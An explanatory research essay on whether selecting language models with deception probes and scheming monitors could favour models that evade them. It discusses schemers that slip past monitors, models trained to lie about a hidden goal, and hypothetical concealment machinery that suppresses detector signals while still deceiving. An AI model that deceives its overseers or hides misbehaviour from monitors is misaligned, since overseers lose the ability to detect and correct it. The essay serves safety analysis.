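# Whether coarse selection can produce sophisticated obfuscation of model internals

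## What it means to select AI models with an interpretability tool

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. One use for its tools is choosing between models. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a language model, each with slightly different data and settings. The developer runs a deception probe on all eight, which is a small program that uses a model's internal state to score how likely it is that the model is lying. The developer keeps the version with the lowest score and trains the next eight from that version's data and settings. The probe never alters any model. After a few rounds, the developer has a model that scores as honest. The model is either honest or dishonest in a way the probe does not detect. The open question is how sophisticated this undetected dishonesty can become, and in particular whether selection can produce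 a model with internal machinery for hiding it.

Each of the eight finished models is a candidate, and its recipe is the data, settings and methods used to make it. A round is one cycle of training candidates, scoring them and choosing what to build on. Redwood Research has already proposed something similar as a safety method. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers who can detect misalignment could learn to remove it "by iterating (or even training) against our detectors", and that this works better the more robust the detector is.

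### What a probe measures

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each change it a little. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay fixed and determine how each layer changes the list. The lists that the layers produce are called activations. They vary with the input and encode what the model has computed about the text so far, in a format that nobody designed.

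A linear probe is about the simplest tool for reading that code. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe it as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a second list, the same length as h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To find w and b, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations, and fit the formula to the labels. The list w defines a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations extend along it, so changing the activations at right angles to w does not change the score.

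Some open models encode deception along many directions, which makes that weakness less serious than it would be if they used only one and could move it. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) fitted linear probes to deceptive and honest arguments from a range of open models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70 to 80% accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. The paper also searched for further directions that encoded deception by repeatedly removing those already found, and counted 20 in one 3-billion-weight model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A single linear probe therefore detects only one of many directions, and a larger probe can combine several.

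A probe is one kind of detector. Detectors are tests that score a model for misbehaviour using its internals, its written reasoning or its outputs. The user sets a threshold, and the detector flags any case that scores above it. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of deceptive cases that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on a large Qwen model working as an agent. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that followed the start of a hidden side task than a strong language model reading the transcript did. Probes now work well enough that a developer might want to use them to choose models.

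These rates depend on the situation as well as the probe, though. The same researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards renting chips from "Bird Labs", an invented cloud company, and to deny having any such goal. At a 2% false positive rate, their most flexible probe caught 94% of the false denials. When the instructions marked the user as a free-tier customer, the model did not promote Bird Labs but still denied the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the role the model plays for free-tier users might be said to "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag the denials as lies, but its results were no guide to whether the model had a hidden goal. A developer who tested only that role would have seen very few flags.

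These figures are also based on individual statements, but a developer choosing between candidates needs to know what share of misaligned *models* fail the test. There is less evidence on that. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models that had been deliberately trained to have hidden goals. On five, a lie scored higher than an honest denial at least 90% of the time. On another, which had learned to underperform at mathematics, the figure was 63% (chance is 50%). It rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers argue that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal.

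Lying matters to the developer mainly as a sign of misalignment, which here means a standing tendency to act against what developers and users intend, rather than a lack of skill. Misalignment need not be dramatic. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) repeats the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's list of faults in current models: overselling incomplete work, playing down problems, and cheating on tasks. In the extreme case, a model has a secret goal that it pursues when it can. Detectors cover this range unevenly. Hollinsworth and colleagues built theirs to find "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, and did not try to catch misleading but true statements. A model that plays down its failures without stating a falsehood could therefore score as honest even with no obfuscation of its internals.

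### Where the score goes

A developer can put a detector's score to use in three places, and they differ in how much of it reaches the weights.

The most direct is the loss, the number that training tries to make small. An algorithm called gradient descent works out, for every weight, which way to nudge it to reduce the loss, and then nudges all of them, many thousands of times over. Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes adding a probe's score to the loss and differentiating through it. The loss becomes the task loss plus λp, where λ sets how much the probe counts. For a linear probe, the chain rule gives the effect of any weight θ on the score:

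dp/dθ = p(1 − p) w·(dh/dθ)

The formula includes the probe's direction w, so each step corrects every weight to move the activations off that direction. The correction does not distinguish between making the model lie less and making it encode its lies somewhere else. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls this a strong signal on how to break the probe.

Reinforcement learning lets the probe influence the weights less directly. The model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely. If the developer subtracts λp from the reward, the probe affects the size of each update, but no derivative of p enters the calculation. The update uses one number per answer, which doesn't indicate which activations to change, so the model has to produce an evasive answer before training can favour it. *In (highly contingent!)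 defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) describes such a case in a footnote about a hypothetical brain-like system that stores beliefs and desires separately. Training would not directly create a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm, but if one occurred by chance, the reward would make it more frequent. A partly evasive plan might also receive enough reward for training to lead gradually to a fully evasive one.

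Nanda and a commenter on his essay disagree about whether leaving out the gradients is safer, and neither offers a measurement. Nanda finds it less worrying but says he does not know how much harder it makes a probe to break. The commenter expects it to be worse, because gradients through one probe would mostly defeat that probe, while cruder pressure might produce changes that defeat other probes too.

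Both of these count as training against a detector, because the score changes the model's weights. The developer with eight candidates is selecting with a detector, because running the probe leaves each model's weights unchanged. The developer learns only which candidate scored lowest, and this affects weights only in the next round, through the recipe. (If the developer continues training the winner instead of starting afresh, it also affects them through the winner's weights.) A training run can make many thousands of corrections, while a round of selection makes one choice, which can only favour differences the candidates already have.

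### The warnings against training on internals

The best-known statement of the danger comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that explicitly optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts optimises partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He summarises this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

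Three years later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned this into a rule that developers should train on what the model produces, never on what an interpretability technique T shows about how the model produced it, because otherwise "you are training the AI to obfuscate its thinking, and defeat [T]". He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. That is evidence about written reasoning under a training penalty and does not settle what happens to activations.

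Byrnes thinks both warnings are right about straightforward training of language models. Nanda is less sure. He points out that all alignment training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs depends on facts nobody has established yet. He does take seriously the hope of keeping interpretability as a test set, which means holding out a detector that the developer uses only to check the result, and not in training or selection. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that a model trained against a measure can be expected to look good on it whether or not the model is aligned, so a good score afterwards is weak evidence. This partly applies to the eight candidates. The winner's score is low partly because the developer picked the lowest, so a second detector that played no part in the choice would be a fairer test.

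The warnings are not only about inflated scores but also about models changing in ways that defeat the detector. It is not obvious that this would happen if a developer only chose among models. Mowshowitz thinks it would, at least to some degree, because any information from a monitor that affects "this or any other LLM in any way" adds to the pressure. He quotes a fable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog blocks all gradients from a model's written reasoning and declares it free of optimisation pressure. Toad replies, "But there is still selection pressure." OpenAI's researchers had made a milder version of the point about their own practice of repairing training tasks after a monitor flagged cheating. They wrote that this might exert "a very slight evolutionary pressure" towards cheating that the monitor could not find, though they had seen no evidence of the effect.

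Choosing one model out of eight plainly falls under Mowshowitz's wording, which establishes that some pressure exists. How strong that pressure is and what it could produce are separate questions, and the answers depend on the type of failure.

### How a quiet probe can be wrong

Suppose the winning candidate is misaligned and the probe has missed it. The most innocent explanation is that it passed by chance and nothing in the model caused the miss. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compared a lie detector's scores for different responses to a single example. The scores depended heavily on whether the response was true, but also to some extent on spurious correlations, features that happen to accompany lying without being part of it. If a candidate's answers to the test questions happened to lack such features, it would get a low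 score for lying, but a fresh set of questions would probably expose it.

A representation shift makes detectors less accurate by changing how the model encodes information, but it does not serve to hide anything. In *The Story So Far*, the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which a model stores the concept "cat" at the coordinates [0.8, 0, 0.35], a developer penalises activations that point that way, and the model ends up storing "cat" somewhere else. A shift can also happen without a penalty. Suppose a new mix of training data happens to move the concept "deception" from those same coordinates to [0, 0.9, 0]. A probe whose w is the old set of coordinates gets 0.76 from w·h on the old model and 0 on the new one. Fresh questions would not help, because the probe would still measure the old direction. Fitting a new probe to the new model would help, unless the change left no usable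 direction for the concept.

Purpose-built concealment, by contrast, is internal machinery whose function is to keep misbehaviour from being detected. For example, a model might recognise when it is about to deceive, suppress the signals that detectors rely on at those moments, and still carry out the deception. This requires several parts to work together, and the machinery would serve no function without detectors. This is the strong sense of "sophisticated obfuscation", and it is what makes the warnings alarming. A developer looking only at the probe's score could not tell such a model from one that passed by luck, or from an honest model.

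On one view, choosing among finished models a few times is far too weak to produce sophisticated obfuscation, so a detector used only for selection keeps most of its value. On another view, selection repeated over many rounds favours any broad changes that keep detector scores low, and sufficiently broad changes could make many detectors fail at once, including those the developer held out.

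## What filtering finished models does to the odds

In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that discarding models that fail a misalignment test is very different from training a model until it passes. His essay, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, describes an imaginary developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts, most of the ideas are bad. A candidate trained from a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of being aligned, which is the base rate. The developer has a detector that passes 90% of aligned candidates and fails 90% of misaligned ones. However, a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would be enough to make it pass.

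Suppose the developer tries 1,000 ideas. About 100 of the candidates are aligned and about 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass. Half of the candidates that pass are therefore aligned, so a developer who keeps the first candidate that passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model. Since 180 candidates in 1,000 pass, finding one that passes takes about 5.6 training runs on average.

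Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The odds before the test are 10 to 90, or 1/9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the two gives 1, or even odds. The odds before the test depend on how good the ideas are, and the likelihood ratio depends on how good the detector is.

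Now suppose the developer adds the detector's score to the loss instead. Of the 900 misaligned candidates, 810 would have failed, and each of those has a nearby version that is just as misaligned but passes. If gradient descent moves them there, all 1,000 candidates pass and only 100 are aligned, so a candidate that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. This outcome is a plausible guess. Nobody can derive the path training would take, and some of the 810 might become aligned instead.

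Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Training against the detector has this effect because it changes the models until passing no longer has much to do with being aligned. Discarding the candidates that fail does not change the ones that pass. The developer is drawing at random from those that pass, and half of them are aligned no matter how many candidates failed first.

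### Weaker detectors and related ideas

The 50% figure depends on a fairly good detector and a base rate that is not too low. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, filtering moves the odds of alignment from 1/99 to 2/99, so a candidate that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Current probes can do at least as well as the imaginary detector on some tests. In a comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If a test of whole models had those error rates, passing it would have a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.06, or about 16, and would raise a model's chance of being aligned from a 10% base rate to 64%. But the measured rates are for statements, not whole models, and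 the share of misaligned models that would pass is still unknown.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to measure what share of the most worrying models a detector catches. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need cases they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. A detector that catches 90% of models like these could catch a very different share of models that scheme of their own accord.

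MacDermott's calculation also assumes that each idea independently has a 10% chance of working. But the ideas would come from the same research community and probably share many assumptions, so they might tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy and each idea works 20% of the time, and a 50% chance that none of the ideas work. The average base rate is still 10%. In the easy case, a pass raises the odds of alignment from 20:80 to 180:80, a 69% chance. In the hard case, the chance is zero, but a misaligned candidate still passes eventually. A developer who keeps going until something passes therefore has about a 35% chance of getting an aligned model, the average of 69% and zero.

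The number of candidates that fail before one passes is evidence about whether that one is aligned. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But 26% of candidates pass in the easy case and only 10% in the hard case, so a long run of failures suggests that none of the ideas work. If ten candidates fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that the eleventh is aligned is only about 19%. A developer who reports the winner's score without the number of rejected candidates leaves out important evidence.

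### Passing a mark and coming first

MacDermott's developer keeps the first candidate to pass a fixed mark. The developer with eight candidates does something different, which is to keep the one with the lowest score for lying. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows why going for extreme scores can be a mistake. It treats the score U as the sum of the quality that the developer cares about, V, and an independent error, X:

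U = V + X

As the developer demands higher values of U, the effect on V depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score usually still reflects a good deal of real quality, and stricter selection keeps improving V. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, and V is less heavy-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. In the limit, V is no better than it would be without selection.

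A representation shift could cause an error of this kind. Suppose honest candidates score about 0.1 on a lie probe and most misaligned ones score about 0.6, but one misaligned candidate happens to encode deception in a direction the probe does not measure and scores 0.01. A developer who keeps the lowest-scoring candidate will always choose that one, while a developer who accepts anything below 0.3 is no more likely to choose it than any particular honest one.

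The result depends on the error being independent of quality. One commenter on the post finds this implausible, because a proxy usually works in ordinary situations and fails in unusual ones. Another comment describes a case in which selection fails even without heavy-tailed errors, because only mediocre candidates have large errors and so they get the highest scores. A developer who wants the protection of MacDermott's argument would therefore do better to set a pass mark in advance and choose at random among the candidates that meet it.

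A commenter defending the post also casts some doubt on how different training and selection are, citing a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which reinforcement learning and picking the highest-scoring answers overoptimised a score at the same relative rate. The commenter therefore assumes by default that training does about as well as selection. But that experiment selected among a model's answers, not among finished models. MacDermott's contrast between training and selection depends on a particular weakness, that misaligned models which fail are very close to ones that pass, and gradients through a probe are good at finding such weaknesses.

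### When training on the test could do better

MacDermott's comparison of 50% with 10% also assumes that training against the detector leaves the base rate unchanged. A published reply to the essay points out that training could raise it. Training on a proxy for alignment usually makes the proxy a worse test, which lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also produce more aligned models. The odds formula applies to both methods, so the better method is the one with the higher product of base-rate odds and likelihood ratio.

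In MacDermott's example, discarding failures makes that product 1. If training makes the detector useless, its likelihood ratio falls to 1, and training still gives a higher product if it raises the base rate above 50%. If the ratio falls only from 9 to 3, a base rate above 25% is enough.

The reply suggests that this could happen if models' values become hard to change as training goes on. Pressure to look aligned might give a weak model good values because it cannot yet fake them. The same pressure on a capable model with settled values might only teach it to look aligned. Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors produced both outcomes. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, models trained by reinforcement learning with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies ended up lying more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than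 about 80%, they became honest and lied less than 25% of the time. These models learned from examples in which the human labellers preferred undetected lies, so the honest result is fairly encouraging.

A pass takes 5.6 runs on average, and a developer who can afford only two has a 67% chance of seeing both fail. Training that makes a pass more likely would save money, though the pass would be weaker evidence. The reply recommends another use for a good test, which is to run it on throwaway models to learn which ideas are bad and then drop them. This makes better use of the results than drawing blindly from the same list. Scores from one round then influence the recipes in the next, so the candidates are no longer independent draws from a fixed list and the 50% calculation does not carry over unchanged.

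### What a perfect filter leaves behind

Dividing candidates into aligned and misaligned does not show what kind of misaligned model gets through. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses three groups instead. Scheming means deceiving overseers in order to pursue hidden aims, and a monitor is a detector that looks for it. A is the share of models that are aligned. W is the share of weak schemers, which the monitor catches at least some of the time, and S is the share of strong schemers, which evade it. If a perfect filter removes every weak schemer and does nothing else, the new share of strong schemers is:

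S′ = S / (A + S)

The post gives an example in which a monitor finds scheming in 60% of a developer's checkpoints, and the developer is willing to assume that at most 10% are strong schemers, which the monitor misses. That leaves at least 30% aligned. If the shares are exactly 30%, 60% and 10%, removing every checkpoint the monitor catches leaves 75% aligned and 25% strong schemers. Both shares grow by a factor of 2.5 because the weak schemers are gone. If the monitor had found scheming in only 6% of checkpoints and 84% had been aligned, the share of strong schemers would have risen only from 10% to 10.6%. Frequent detections are therefore a reason to worry about schemers that the monitor misses.

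The post considers training against a monitor and allows for the possibility that training favours one group over the other. R is the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training, divided by the same ratio before. Training increases the share of strong schemers unless R is at least 1 + W/A, which is 3 in the example. A commenter points out that a developer could approximate the perfect filter by restarting training whenever the monitor detects scheming, as long as the runs are independent. R is then exactly 1, so this kind of filtering always increases the share of strong schemers if there are both weak and strong ones to begin with.

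Whether filtering makes the developer worse off depends on what they would have done without it. If they would have deployed the first model regardless, filtering reduces the chance of deploying a schemer of either kind from 70% to 25%. If they would have stopped the project on finding a weak schemer, trying again until a model passes raises the chance of deploying a strong one from 10% to 25%.

Strong schemers include any scheming model that the monitor cannot detect, even if the cause is a representation shift rather than purpose-built concealment. Lucky passes do not fit neatly into this model of filtering, since a perfect filter would not let any through.

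### An example with concealment

The table uses invented numbers to show how many candidates of each kind remain as a developer adds detectors, starting from 100,000 candidates in total. As before, 10% of candidates are aligned, and each detector passes 90% of aligned candidates and 10% of ordinary misaligned ones. One misaligned candidate in 1,000 has purpose-built concealment and passes every detector. The detectors are independent, so passing one does not make an ordinary candidate more likely to pass another.

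| Detectors passed | Aligned | Ordinary misaligned | Concealers | Share aligned | Share concealers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10,000 | 89,910 | 90 | 10% | 0.09% |
| One | 9,000 | 8,991 | 90 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Two | 8,100 | 899 | 90 | 89% | 1.0% |
| Three | 7,290 | 90 | 90 | 98% | 1.2% |

The ordinary misaligned candidates that remain passed by luck, and each new detector removes nine tenths of them. Three detectors reduce the chance that the chosen model is misaligned from 90% to about 2.4%, but they also raise the share of concealers among all remaining candidates about thirteenfold. Concealers make up one in 1,000 misaligned candidates before filtering and half of those that pass all three detectors.

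Adding more detectors soon stops helping. A fourth raises the aligned share slightly, to 98.5%, but a fifth starts to lower it, because by then almost no candidates that passed by luck remain, and each further detector discards a tenth of the aligned candidates and none of the concealers.

The assumption that detectors fail independently is probably the least realistic one, since detectors built from similar data or reading the same layers may well fail on the same models. Suppose that 1% of the misaligned candidates have a representation shift that makes all three detectors miss them. About 900 of these shifted models would pass. Of all the candidates that passed, 87% would be aligned instead of 98%, 11% would be shifted models, and about 1% would be concealers. A developer would then gain much more from refitting the probes to each candidate than from adding a fourth probe of the same type.

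Every row of the table has the same 90 concealers. Their share grows only because other candidates leave, which limits how far it can grow. If a fraction q of all candidates pass, a property can become at most 1/q times as common among those that pass as it was at the start, and it reaches that limit only if every candidate with the property passes. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the same bound for quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the top fraction q of their options. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's original work on quantilizers, gives a version for harm. Choosing at random from the top 10% of options causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as choosing at random from all of them.

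In the example, about 7.5% of candidates pass all three detectors, so the filter can make concealment at most about 13.4 times as common. Concealers reach this limit because they always pass. The developer also has to train an average of 13.4 candidates to find one that passes, because both numbers are 1 divided by the pass rate. So a developer who can train only a few candidates for each one that passes cannot make concealment more than a few times as common by filtering once.

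The most uncertain number in the example is the one concealer per 1,000 misaligned candidates. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* observes that researchers cannot knowingly build a test case of a strong schemer, because a model they could recognize as a schemer would not count as a strong one. If concealers were a thousand times rarer, about one in 80,000 of the candidates that passed three detectors would be a concealer. Filtering can make concealers more common among the remaining candidates, but training has to produce them first, so if the recipes never produced any, there would be none after filtering. The limit of 1/q applies to one filter and a fixed set of recipes, and would have to be recalculated if the candidates that passed became the starting point for new ones.

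## How much a choice among a few models can change

When a developer picks one model out of eight, only the identity of the winner passes into the next round. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight options, so the choice carries at most 3 bits. In general, a choice among N candidates carries at most log₂ N bits, and fewer if the developer could have guessed the winner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* measures optimisation of any kind in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. If one in 1,000 random candidates would do at least as well as the model a developer ended up with, that result represents about 10 bits of optimisation, however simple or complicated the model is inside.

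Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection shifts the results, because bits only count the options. To compute it, they divide each outcome's probability with selection by its probability without, take the logarithm, and average over the outcomes that selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Best-of-N means drawing N times and keeping the highest score, and its KL divergence is easy to work out. Let u be the share of random draws that an outcome beats. Without selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a density of N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all fall below it. The average logarithm of that density is

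KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this as an upper bound, and it is exact when no two draws can tie. For eight candidates, it is 1.20 nats, or 1.7 bits. This is less than 3 bits because the best of eight is not always in the top eighth of all possible candidates. About a third of the time, none of the eight is. The shift is smaller still if the candidates are often identical. A bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) falls to zero as one outcome becomes certain, as expected, because choosing among eight copies of the same model changes nothing.

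The effect of choosing the best model is easiest to measure in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of eight models is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it.

| Candidates | Bits (at most) | KL divergence (nats) | Best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 property appears |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
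| 2 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.8% |
| 32 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 63% |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 8 candidates to 16 adds one bit of selection but raises the average quality of the best candidate by only a third of a standard deviation. A better selection method would not help much either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method that moves the distribution by K nats can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). For 1.20 nats the limit is 1.55σ, and taking the best of eight already achieves 1.42σ.

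### What a few bits can reach

If misaligned candidates' scores on a lie probe are normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score among eight candidates will be about 0.53 on average. That still fails if passing requires a score of 0.30 or lower. A score of 0.30 is six standard deviations below the mean, and only about one candidate in a billion would score that low. Finding such a candidate takes about 30 bits of selection, while one round of choosing among eight provides 3.

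Choosing one of eight models in each of ten rounds carries at most 30 bits, since there are about a billion (8 to the tenth power) possible sequences of choices. This takes 80 models in total, whereas a single choice among 80 models carries only 6.3 bits. How much the developer gains from the extra rounds depends on inheritance, the degree to which a winner's properties carry over to the next round's candidates. If inheritance is complete and each round has the same spread of scores, the average score falls by about 0.07 a round and the fifth winner would typically pass. This is faster than the bit count suggests, because inherited changes add up and later candidates range much further from the starting point than the first eight could. With no inheritance, round ten starts from the same average score as round one.

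Some properties are either present or absent. If one occurs in one candidate in 1,000, the chance that it appears among eight is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Over ten rounds, the chance rises to only 7.7% if the rate stays the same. Purpose-built concealment may be much rarer than that. If it needed three parts, and each appeared independently in 1% of candidates, one candidate in a million would have all three. Repeated rounds would help only if a single part lowered the score by itself, so that the developer kept it before the others appeared.

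### The comparison with gradient descent

Gradient descent gets far more information from the same probe. In a model with a billion weights, each step uses a billion numbers, one for each weight's effect on the score. To get those numbers without gradients, a developer would have to nudge one weight, score the model, put the weight back and repeat this a billion times for a single step. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* contrasts gradient descent with animal breeding, where a breeder has to wait generations for a mutation that happens to help.

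*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts GPT-4 at about a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens of training data, or roughly 3 bits of storage capacity per token. At that rate, the 30 bits from ten rounds of selection correspond to ten tokens of text, about half a sentence. Capacity is not the same as what a model learned, but the gap between ten tokens and ten trillion is so large that the distinction hardly matters.

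However, low bit counts have led people to underestimate reinforcement learning, which also gets little information from each attempt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates roughly 1 bit per episode and recommends training fewer weights for that reason. The reward is a single number, often just pass or fail, for an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. People have argued from this that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour that the base model already has, yet it has been very successful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle. But reinforcement learning has many more attempts to learn from than a developer has rounds of selection. At 1 bit each, 10,000 episodes would supply over 300 times as much information as ten rounds of choosing among eight models.

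Evolution strategies come closer to selection. They make randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and shift the original weights towards the alterations that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of billion-weight language models this way, without computing gradients. Their method beat established reinforcement learning methods on several measures and was less prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring). According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), they used 30 copies at a time, although researchers had long assumed the method needed thousands.

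This counts as training, and each update combines all 30 scores instead of keeping one winner. Still, 30 numbers per step can steer a billion weights if there are enough steps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining, by contrast, needs large populations. These two results don't establish a law, but they fit the idea that coarse scores can adjust what a model already has with much less compute than they need to build something new.

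### What the count leaves out

Bits of selection measure how unlikely the chosen model was, given what the recipes produce, but they don't limit how complicated it can be. If half of a developer's candidates had complete concealment machinery, one bit would be enough to choose a model with it, because training would already have built the machinery. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* makes the related point that, in control generally, one bit of knowledge can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimisation, but only if the world is already set up to allow it.

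So the effect of selection depends heavily on how common the evading property is. If one in five misaligned candidates had a representation shift that lowered its score, 83% of groups of eight misaligned candidates would include at least one with that shift.

Research suggests that random changes to a large model improve its task performance surprisingly often. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes adding random noise to a pretrained model's weights many times, keeping the copies that scored best on a task, and combining their answers by vote. With large models, this was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. For small models, improved versions were so rare that finding them took a structured method such as gradient descent.

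*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) applied a similar search to 18 models. It made 300 altered copies, kept the 20 with the highest scores (a little under 4 bits of selection) and tested them on new questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search found improved copies, or "experts", in 12 of the models. It found none in any model for the three behaviours that are confined to the narrowest ranges of weights.

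*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports similar gains from choosing among variants made by adding a fixed random bias to the model's output scores, without changing its weights. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing and voting rather than from experts among the nearby weights. None of these searches used a detector, but the contrast between wide and narrow targets probably matters for detectors too. If many different changes weaken a probe, a few candidates may well include one of them. Concealment that depends on precisely coordinated weights would be more like the three behaviours that random search never found.

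The count also assumes that the developer sees only which candidate won, but researchers normally see much more. Testing eight candidates on 200 questions each produces 1,600 results, each flagged or not, and someone can read the flagged answers. *Intentional design*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that an expert's feedback in ordinary language carries far more useful information than a single reward or preference label. A researcher might notice that most of the flags come from one type of task and remove that task from the next recipe. This could remove the cause of the lying, or only the examples in which the probe could detect it. Either way, the limit of 3 bits per round would no longer apply.

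### Choosing among answers

In the experiments closest to the eight-candidate case, researchers used a score only to choose, but they chose among one model's answers or among checkpoints from a single training run. Separately trained models differ from one another in ways that those answers and checkpoints do not.

The classic study of answers is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model that rates answers, and they used one with 6 billion weights in place of human judgement, so that they could know the "true" quality of every answer. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to imitate its preferences. Another language model wrote answers, and the researchers optimised these against a small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of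 the KL divergence, the true quality R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In both cases true quality rises, peaks and then falls, even though the small reward model's score keeps improving. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the harm from overoptimisation grew more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the results well.

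Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n to get the same effect. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods gave much more similar results, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true quality. If the same holds for choosing among models, choosing one of eight protects mainly by not raising the score very much. A given improvement in the score is not obviously more trustworthy because selection produced it.

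The paper also shows how to estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, each accounts for a share of the lead proportional to its variance. When half the variation in probe scores is noise, half of the lead is luck, which is how lucky passes arise. True quality later falls for a different reason. The researchers think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They did not expect any model in the study to manipulate the reward model on purpose, because the models were too weak, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can. The results therefore provide little evidence about purpose-built concealment.

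A developer who refits the probe in each round might get some protection. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting reinforcement learning into k stages, with a new reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds β·d·log k to the final quality but does not reduce the loss from noise.

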